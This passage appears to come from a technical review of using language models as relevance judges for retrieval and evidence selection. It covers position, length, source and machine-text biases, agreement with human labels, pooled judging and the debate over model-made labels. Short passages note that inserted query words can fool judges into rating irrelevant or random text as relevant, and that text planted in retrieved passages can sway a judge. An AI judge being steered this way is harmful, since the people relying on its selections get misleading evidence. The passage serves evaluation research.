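- **Combined:** use the rubric and reasoning in one prompt, in both orders.

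The other four used votes among several calls or models, a reference answer, or a fuller combination. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people on 400 pairs from MT-Bench:

| Judge | Baseline | Swap | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
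| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined correction agreed with people most often and cost about $0.001 per comparison, compared with $0.015 for Claude. The combined correction's gains for Claude and Flash remained significant after Soumik adjusted for testing 20 combinations. The paper is inconsistent about whether Claude's gain from reasoning alone also remained significant.

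These gains mostly don't come from removing style or length bias. With the combined correction, Claude's preference for markdown rose from 0.68 to 0.73. The preference for length rose for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o's rising from −0.04 to 0.28. But reasoning alone reduced the markdown preference, to 0.49 for Claude and 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correction can therefore improve agreement with people while leaving the judge just as sensitive to formatting.

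The best correction also depends on the material. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal, swapping the order of the answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 11 percentage points. A verdict that changed after the swap became a tie, and ties always counted as wrong. Reasoning raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87%.

### Length and wording in passages

Yu and colleagues tested one feature at a time on TREC passages, using the same four small models as in their swap test. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each passage in four ways and then checked that the meaning was the same. Switching between the active and passive voice made little difference. Summaries consistently got lower grades than the originals. Expanding a passage raised a low grade but sometimes lowered a high one, so shortening lowered grades more reliably than lengthening raised them. However,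 Gemini checked its own rewrites, so some summaries may have lost useful detail.

That penalty could matter for E, a short council notice. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) examined more than 4,000 cases in which the correct document was at most a fifth as long as the longest irrelevant one. RankGPT with GPT-4 ranked the correct document above the longer one in 67% of them. A method that used all of a smaller model's attention heads did so in only 31%, or 59% after calibration. The documents also differed in content, so the failures aren't all due to length.

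Yu and colleagues also tested wording by adding a sentence to passages that both people and models had graded irrelevant. An added sentence that repeated words from the question raised the models' grades even when it contained no answer. The effect was severe for Gemma and much weaker for Qwen. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) had earlier found that query words could make GPT-4 label even a string of random words as relevant.

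The opposite error, underrating a passage that answers the question in different words, matters just as much when choosing evidence. When the added sentence was worded this way, most models gave the passage a 1 or 2 and rarely a 3. Models could underrate a notice about "the Mill Lane crossing" for the same reason.

### What makes a web page convincing

Wan and colleagues studied older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. They collected web texts that supported opposite answers to 238 contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one text from each side and answered yes or no. A text's win rate was how often the model gave the answer that text supported.

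Compared with the control edit, adding scientific references or making the tone more objective either had no effect on a text's win rate or lowered it. Making the text's connection to the question more explicit raised the win rate substantially. Preferring the text with the clearer connection makes sense when the other is off topic, but here both texts were already relevant, and people would normally care about the references.

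Newer studies of live search are less controlled. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) compared pages that GPT-5 cited with pages it visited but didn't cite. The cited pages tended to have more links and more text under each heading, while the pattern for length differed between Japanese and US searches. These differences may not be why GPT-5 cited the pages. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) studied more than 150,000 answers from generative search engines and found that the engines rank pages by how well they match rewritten queries in meaning, then cite mostly from the top. A well-organised page may therefore be cited because it ranks higher before the model chooses.

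### Named sources

Several recent experiments changed only the source named on a text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models texts that had the same meaning but different publishers' names. The larger models strongly preferred some sources, mostly the same ones. The researchers then used real news stories about 3,855 events, each with an article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose.

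Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on live searches for products, hotels and research papers. They compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some sources and avoided others.

They then looked at pairs in which one result met one requirement fewer, and counted the cases where the model selected exactly one of the two:

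| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | Worse result selected (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Hiding the sources weakened the models' preferences, and relabelling the same text with a preferred source made every model select it more often, so the source's name itself had an effect. Results from a preferred site might also be better in ways that the listed requirements don't capture.

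Repetition can also override a model's preference for certain sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models conflicting facts about fictional people and places. The models generally trusted government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals. Showing a social media user's claim twice reversed the preference for the government source in every model, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Naming two users above a single copy of the claim shifted the preference by only six points, so the models were responding more to repeated text than to the number of people who agreed. If D misreported the inspection and three other papers copied it, a model could choose the error over A. Removing near-copies before the comparison reduces this risk.

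Prompts have had mixed success in reducing source effects. Khan and colleagues told models not to favour any source, which barely helped and sometimes made the skew worse. Song and colleagues got better results by using a prompt that addressed the model's assumptions about sources, and by supplying information missing from a result. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes warning the judge about a specific bias, or having it review its first verdict for that bias.

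### Machine-written passages

The evidence on whether judges favour machine-written text is mixed. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite 4,000 TREC passages and Gemini 1.5 Pro grade both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades, and a ranking built from human labels scored about the same with either version (0.868 and 0.883 on the 2019 questions).

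*Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models preferred machine-written summaries to human ones, especially when the two had few words in common. The DeepMind test found no preference, perhaps because a rewritten passage stays close to its original. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for machine-written text but have no detectable extra preference for their own.

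The initial search can also favour human-written or machine-written text, and which one it favours depends on training. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026), the search model Contriever strongly favoured human text after training on a human-written collection, and machine text after training on a machine-written version of the same collection. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) trained three search models on MS MARCO and tested them on nine datasets. E5 favoured machine-written passages on eight of them, but Contriever clearly favoured human-written ones on three. Differences in length explained only part of the preference. A language model that compares the retrieved passages can't correct this bias if the search didn't retrieve the human-written passage.

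### Judges and related rerankers

A judge model may also favour a reranker because the two make similar choices. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* tests this with an artificial ranking that puts the first search's 100 passages in the best order according to human labels. These are the nDCG@10 scores for the 2019 questions:

| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible order | 0.892 | 0.864 |
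| Pairwise reranking with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |

The judge scored both rerankers above a ranking that can't be beaten when scored with human labels. Random grading errors wouldn't normally cause this, so the judge and the rerankers must disagree with the human assessors in some of the same ways. RankT5 isn't a Gemini model, so the effect isn't limited to one model family.

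Meng and colleagues also found preferences between families. Judges made from non-reasoning rerankers favoured other non-reasoning rerankers over the reasoning family Rank1. But agreement between a judge and a related reranker isn't always an error, as the human check on the zerank models showed.

### When a preference is a bias

An inspection report deserves some extra trust about a cracked hanger. A longer passage may also cover its subject in more depth, so a judge that prefers longer passages in an ordinary pool may be right. But it is wrong to prefer the padded copy of A, because the copy adds no facts and leaves less room for E.

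Statistical corrections alone can't separate a preference for length from a preference for better content. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, added terms for length, model family and position to the Bradley–Terry model and fitted it to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench answers. The length effect was 0.163 per standard deviation, so an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong one would win about 54% of the time. The effect for answers from GPT-4's own family was 0.411, or about 60%, though the paper gives no confidence interval for it. If the longer answers were also more thorough, subtracting the length effect would remove some of the credit they deserved for thoroughness. Only a test that holds content fixed can show how much of the effect comes from length alone.

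Even when the content is held fixed, a model's preference for a named source can be reasonable. Khan and colleagues found that models chose papers labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for health topics and 19% for computer vision, which is a reasonable use of the name. It is also reasonable to prefer passage A because inspectors wrote it, but not to prefer a hotel that meets fewer of the user's requirements because of the booking site.

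Some of these effects are easy to prevent. A program can convert all passages to plain text and hide publishers' names while the judge checks relevance, then show the names when the judge compares authority. Text that someone has planted in a passage can also influence the judge, so a search system should treat everything it retrieves as untrusted.

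## Checking the choices against people and final answers

A judge model can be consistent, and unaffected by length and style, and still choose passages that people wouldn't. The most direct check is to compare its choices with people's on the kind of questions the system will get.

### The acceptance test

1. **Collect the pairs.** Take questions from real users and pairs of passages from their candidate pools. About half should be clear cases, such as A against B, and half close ones, such as A against D. A rough guess at which is which is enough.
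2. **Have at least three people choose blind.** They work separately and don't know what the model chose. They get the same criteria and source details as the model, see each pair in a random order, and can reply "tie".
3. **Measure how often the people agree with one another.** If they rarely do, the criteria need rewriting before anyone tests the model.
4. **Compare the model with the people.** The model judges each pair in both orders, and a flip counts as a tie.

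Suppose the model and a person make the same choice in 150 of 200 cases. That is 75%, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) ≈ 0.06

so the true rate is probably between 69% and 81%. The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the 200 pairs come from only 20 questions, the real margin is wider, because a model that misreads one question may get all ten of its pairs wrong.

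Whether 75% is good depends on how often people agree with each other. Suppose two people agree on 80% of pairs. If every pair has a better passage and people make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each person is right about 89% of the time. Agreement with the human choices would then be:

| Reference | A perfect judge | Another person |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choices | 89% | 80% |
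| The majority of three people | 96% | 86% |

If two people agree 80% of the time, a model that matches one person 75% of the time may be as good as another person, because the difference is within the margin of error. But a model that matches the majority choice of three people only 75% of the time is clearly worse than a fourth person would be.

The total can also hide poor performance on close cases. The 150 agreements might consist of 92 in 100 clear cases and 58 in 100 close ones. The margin of error for the close cases is about ten points, so the model might be doing no better than chance on them.

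For yes/no labels, the agreement rate needs a correction for chance. If 90% of the passages in a test are relevant, a model that always replies "relevant" agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, so a model that labels every passage "relevant" has a kappa of 0. For forced choices between two passages in a random order, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason.

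### Single labels and rankings of systems

People who use a judge model to compare search systems mainly need it to put the systems in the right order. A method can do that well and still be mediocre on individual passages. Arabzadeh and Clarke measured both, using GPT-4o to judge passages in several ways:

- **Binary:** the model replies yes or no.
- **Graded:** UMBRELA gives a grade from 0 to 3.
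- **Pairwise:** the model compares passages in both orders, and a passage's score is its number of wins over a sample of the others.
- **Facts from the question:** a method called Exam has the model write ten short questions that good passages should answer, then checks each passage against them.
- **Facts from the passages:** AutoNuggetizer extracts facts from passages already judged relevant, keeps up to 20, and checks which of them each passage supports.

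For individual passages, they used the 2019–2021 TREC questions and the 200 test questions from ANTIQUE, a larger collection of open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers. They divided the passages for each question into "best", "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the same groups Yu and colleagues later used. They then counted how often each method ordered two passages the same way as the human grades.

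Pairwise judgement agreed with people most often. When people had labelled one passage "best" and the other "unacceptable", it agreed with them on 91% of pairs, compared with 79% for UMBRELA and 77% for AutoNuggetizer. On the harder pairs, "best" against "acceptable", it agreed on 71%. Binary judgement tied on 77% of those harder pairs, since both passages usually deserve a yes. The comparison gives no credit for ties, so methods with coarse labels score lower partly because those labels can't capture small differences.

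The order of the methods changed when Arabzadeh and Clarke used the labels to rank the systems submitted to TREC. These are the values of Kendall's τ between each ranking and the official one:

| Labels | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human grades, with the new measure | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Binary | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| Graded (UMBRELA) | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Pairwise | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
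| Facts from the question, best version | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| Facts from the passages, all facts | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |

The official ranking uses nDCG@10, which needs grades rather than wins or facts, so Arabzadeh and Clarke scored each system by how closely its results matched the best order the labels allow. The top row shows how much this change of measure alters the ranking even with human grades. In 2021, binary labels did almost as well as the human grades.

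A τ of about 0.9 is a sensible target. When two sets of people independently labelled the same TREC collection in the 1990s, the two resulting system rankings had a τ of 0.896, although the kappa for individual labels was 0.52. Model labels often have a kappa between 0.3 and 0.5 with human labels, and seven research groups that tried their own prompts on one set of passages all got 0.45 or lower.

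Rankings of systems remain stable despite this much disagreement because each system's score averages many labels. Binary and graded labels may also have an advantage in reproducing the official ranking, because that ranking comes from grades. Averaging doesn't help someone choosing evidence, because each user gets one evidence set. Agreement on individual passages matters more for that purpose, and the results favour pairwise judgement. But Arabzadeh and Clarke inferred the human preferences from grades instead of having people compare passages, so the acceptance test is still necessary. They also suggest saving human effort by having people check only the UMBRELA grades that conflict with the model's own pairwise choices.

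*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tests programs that label passages and recommends checking both kinds of agreement for any source of labels. On TREC questions from 2019 to 2022, the programs' labels ranked systems with a τ of 0.87 to 0.91, and a version supplied with 16 labels reached 0.93 to 0.94. A classifier supplied with the same labels gave grades that were too high, which raised every system's nDCG@10. It also ranked the systems less accurately, with a τ 0.06 to 0.09 lower on the questions from 2020 onwards.

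### Pooled judging

A company that chooses between search models has to repeat the comparison whenever a new one comes out. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at JPMorganChase does this. The team combines each system's top 100 documents and has GPT-4.1 grade each document once, from 0 to 2. When they add a system, GPT-4.1 grades only the documents that no earlier system found.

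They tested the method with 11 systems on four benchmarks. Each benchmark has 55 pairs of systems, and the table shows how often GPT-4.1's labels and the human labels favoured the same system on nDCG@10:

| Benchmark | Subject | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| FiQA | Finance questions | 49 of 55 (89%) |
| TREC-COVID | Medical research | 43 of 55 (78%) |
| Natural Questions | General questions | 50 of 55 (91%) |
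| FinRAGBench-V | Financial documents | 49 of 55 (89%) |

That is 87% overall. The paper's headline figure is 97%, which excuses some of the disagreements. Nelson and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times and excused a disagreement if the human-labelled order of the two systems reversed in more than 5% of the samples. By their count, this excused 20 of 27 disagreements and left seven in 220 pairs. (The table implies 29 disagreements. If the other two were also real, the figure would be 96%.)

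The 97% is generous because it counts a pair of systems as a success even when the human labels don't show which one is better. Those pairs provide little evidence about the model's labels. The success rate for pairs where the human labels do show a better system would be more informative.

GPT-4.1's labels also raised the systems' scores, by an average of 51% on FiQA and 17% on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, the increase was 46% for BM25 and 2% for another system, although Nelson and colleagues describe it as approximately uniform across systems. A difference that large could easily reverse the order of two systems with similar scores.

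The team used about 766,000 judgements, which cost roughly $800, to compare 62 configurations of a news search system. Judging each configuration separately would have taken 3.8 million judgements. Grading every new document also prevented an old problem with pooled labels. When the researchers instead counted documents that only one family of systems had found as irrelevant, 19 pairs of systems changed order.

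All 11 systems were first-stage searches, so the study doesn't test whether GPT-4.1 can fairly compare rerankers built from language models. Such rerankers are the systems most likely to make the same mistakes as GPT-4.1.

### The dispute over model-made labels

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that model-made labels are unsuitable for evaluation however well they match human ones. Soboroff works at NIST, which runs TREC. The argument starts from the idea that retrieval and evaluation are both predictions of relevance, and continues as follows:

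1. An evaluation treats one set of predictions, the labels, as the truth.
2. A system gets a perfect score only by reproducing the order those labels imply.
3. A system that is better than the labels must sometimes disagree with them, and it loses points each time.
4. If a model made the labels, nobody can measure an improvement on that model. If the same model is part of the search system, the evaluation is also circular.

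Suppose the judge model fails to identify "the Mill Lane crossing" in E as the Ashford bridge. It gives A and D a 2 and everything else a 0. A reranker that makes the same mistake returns A and D, and its nDCG over two places is 1. A better reranker returns A and E and scores 2 / (2 + 2/1.58) ≈ 0.61. A better reranker could therefore look worse than the one it should replace.

Soboroff accepts that human labels impose the same limit, since a system better than the assessors would also score below 1. Soboroff still prefers human labels because search systems are supposed to understand documents as well as people do, so human performance, unlike a particular model's, is a meaningful ideal.

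However, a limit on the score doesn't by itself stop a judge from correctly ranking two systems that are both better than it is. Suppose the judge mislabels 20% of passages at random as relevant or irrelevant. A system that is right about 90% of passages will agree with the judge on 74% of them, and one that is right about 95% will agree on 77%, so the better system still scores higher. But if the judge also makes all of the weaker system's mistakes, the weaker system will agree with it on 90% of passages, well above the better system's 77%. Shared errors, like those of Gemini and the two rerankers in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, are therefore a bigger danger than the judge's limited ability.

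Relevance labels can favour systems that return the same documents as other systems. In an experiment published in 2001, Soboroff and two colleagues picked documents at random from the combined results of TREC systems and labelled them relevant. Judged by these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. According to a later analysis, the random labels favoured documents that many systems had found, so the best systems lost points for finding documents that others had missed.

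*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) already gave the main defences of model labels. A judge model could be better than the systems it evaluates if it is too expensive to use for search, or if it has information that those systems lack. The paper concedes that the first defence fails if someone uses the judge to rerank a small number of documents, which is how evidence selection works. Soboroff considers cost a temporary engineering problem but accepts the second defence. For example, a model trained on human labels for the test questions could fairly evaluate systems that never saw those labels.

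Another defence is that human labels are worse than people assume. Natural Questions has only about one labelled document per question, and in the human study from Rubric-Calibrated Preferences, annotators rejected more than a third of the documents that benchmarks had labelled relevant. A judge model can label the unlabelled documents, but Yu and colleagues warn that grades that are too high can hide real differences between systems.

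The dispute intensified after TREC's 2024 evaluation, when the organisers reported that UMBRELA's labels ranked systems almost as the human labels did and could replace them for that purpose. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, reply that a close match may only mean the model is "a strong ranking method, rather than a valid evaluation metric". A high τ on past systems can't settle whether the metric is valid, because the problem appears when developers start building systems that resemble the judge.

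The two sides disagree less about how to use model labels in practice. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* proposes using noisy model labels to choose which variants deserve human evaluation, and considers tests with real users the most faithful measure. Soboroff accepts model labels as rough training data and suggests using models to look for assessors' mistakes.

More recent papers haven't settled the argument. In *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*, Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) note that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about how well models' judgments match people's, and that most of them covered ordinary text search. Meng and colleagues point out that many papers warn about circularity but few measure it. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) treat the problem as one of validity, meaning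 whether an evaluation measures what people want from a search system.

A team choosing a reranker would be safest using model labels to narrow a long list of candidates and having people make the final comparison, particularly if the leading reranker and the judge come from the same model family.

### The quality of the final answer

Evidence is supposed to lead to a correct answer, so the answer provides a second test. The same answering model gets the same questions with different evidence, and someone checks its answers against known ones. (The coverage scores in SetwiseEvalKit can't replace this test, because their correlation with answer quality came mostly from a few very good or bad systems.)

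A useful test has at least four conditions. The scores here are invented:

| Evidence | Correct, all questions | Correct, questions the model can't answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0% |
| Top two from the first search | 55% | 25% |
| Two chosen by the judge model | 70% | 50% |
| Two chosen by people | 80% | 67% |

The condition without evidence is necessary because the answering model may answer correctly without a passage. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) includes this baseline for the same reason. The last column leaves out the 40% of questions that the model can answer alone, assuming it still gets them right with passages. The judge's advantage over the first search then grows from 15 points to 25. Reporting both columns is useful because a bad passage can also make a model get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly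 alone.

*RAG-Stress* (2026) edits the evidence itself. For the Ashford question, a tester could change "cracked hanger" in A to "corroded bearing". If the model still names the hanger as the cause, its answer didn't come from A.

Giving the answering model evidence chosen by people shows how much it could gain from a better choice, and when the model itself is the weak point. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about visual evidence in long documents, compares answers from the needed pages alone with answers from the top three pages of a search. When the search had found every needed page, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 percentage points with the search results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Someone testing a selector with Gemini 2.5 Flash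 could therefore blame the selector for the answering model's mistakes. When the search missed a needed page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 35 to 39 points, so they still depended heavily on good evidence.

Answering models also have position effects. A well-known one is "lost in the middle", where a model makes less use of information in the middle of a long prompt. Gabín, Perez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, tried to reproduce such effects with current models because earlier results conflicted. They found that much of the variation came from the choice of questions, and that a small set could hide or exaggerate an order effect. They also traced discrepancies with a recent industry study to its small number of questions and its use of model judges.

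With real search results, the effects of passage order and the amount of text depended strongly on the answering model and the quality of the search. Results from artificial tests, in which the researchers know and supply the right documents, didn't always carry over. A tester should therefore order passages by the same rule in every condition. If one selector returns A then E and another returns E then A, the evidence is the same, so any difference in the answers comes from the order or from chance. Gabín and colleagues also recommend drawing repeated samples of different sizes to find out how many questions are needed for a stable result.

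Final answers are a noisier measure of selection than direct comparisons of passages, but they can show when a selector picks passages that people like without improving the answers. If the two tests disagree, the four conditions help locate the problem.

### Replacing the judge

A team without human labels might repeat its comparison with a judge from another company. Lagonsin reports that Google's guidance recommends running at least two different models and says their consensus can reveal problems without immediate human review. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested how useful this check is. They preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main results.

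They used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users vote for one of two chatbot answers. Five judge models compared the same answers in both orders. The votes clearly favoured one system in 23 of the 33 pairs of systems, and Han and Kim checked whether each judge also reached a statistically significant conclusion, and whether it was the same one:

| Judge | Kappa with voters | τ with voters' ranking | Conclusions | Matched voters |
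|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 14 | 7 |

Han and Kim had predicted that the median τ would be above 0.8 even though the judges often disagreed with individual votes. It was 0.667, so changing the judge could change the ranking considerably. (When Nelson and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on TREC-COVID, the two judges disagreed on 27% of documents but agreed on 89% of system pairs. The choice of judge may matter less for documents, though that was a single dataset.)

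Requiring two judges from different companies to agree raised the average share of correct conclusions from 80% to 90%. Nearly all of this gain came from filtering out GPT-6 Luna's mistakes. When Luna and either of the other low-cost judges had to agree, seven of eight conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairs had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from checking each other because each made only one mistake, and it was the same one.

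Collecting more verdicts didn't correct a judge that matched the voters poorly. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna failed to reproduce it on 16 pairs, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair.

The study is small, and the improvement from agreement depends on one judge, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, and they say the reasons were logistical. The votes show what users liked, so Opus may have disagreed with them because it was more careful about correctness.

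How much a second judge adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 80% of the time in a choice between two passages:

| Overlap in their mistakes | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| What independence would produce | 68% | 94% |
| Half of each judge's mistakes | 80% | 87.5% |
| All of them | 100% | 80% |

The judges agree more when their errors overlap more, so high agreement can be a bad sign. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that models can agree because they share a bias or a preference for one position. In Han and Kim's data, all three low-cost judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8% of the comparisons where each chose a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Some of the observed disagreements probably came from unusual votes, since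 each comparison had only one voter.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small study of legal reasoning. On comprehensiveness, three judge models had an agreement score of 0.41, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while three people had only 0.09. Each model's scores correlated weakly with the people's average, at 0.16 to 0.33. Because the people hardly agreed, their average is a poor reference, and these correlations may understate how good the models were.

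The human choices from the acceptance test can show how much two judges' errors overlap. If each judge disagrees with the human majority on 50 of 200 pairs, independent errors would coincide on about 12 or 13 pairs. If they coincide on 35, the second judge mostly makes the same mistakes as the first, and a few more human labels would help more than a third judge. The best pairs to send to people first are those on which the judges disagree, along with a random sample of those on which they agree.
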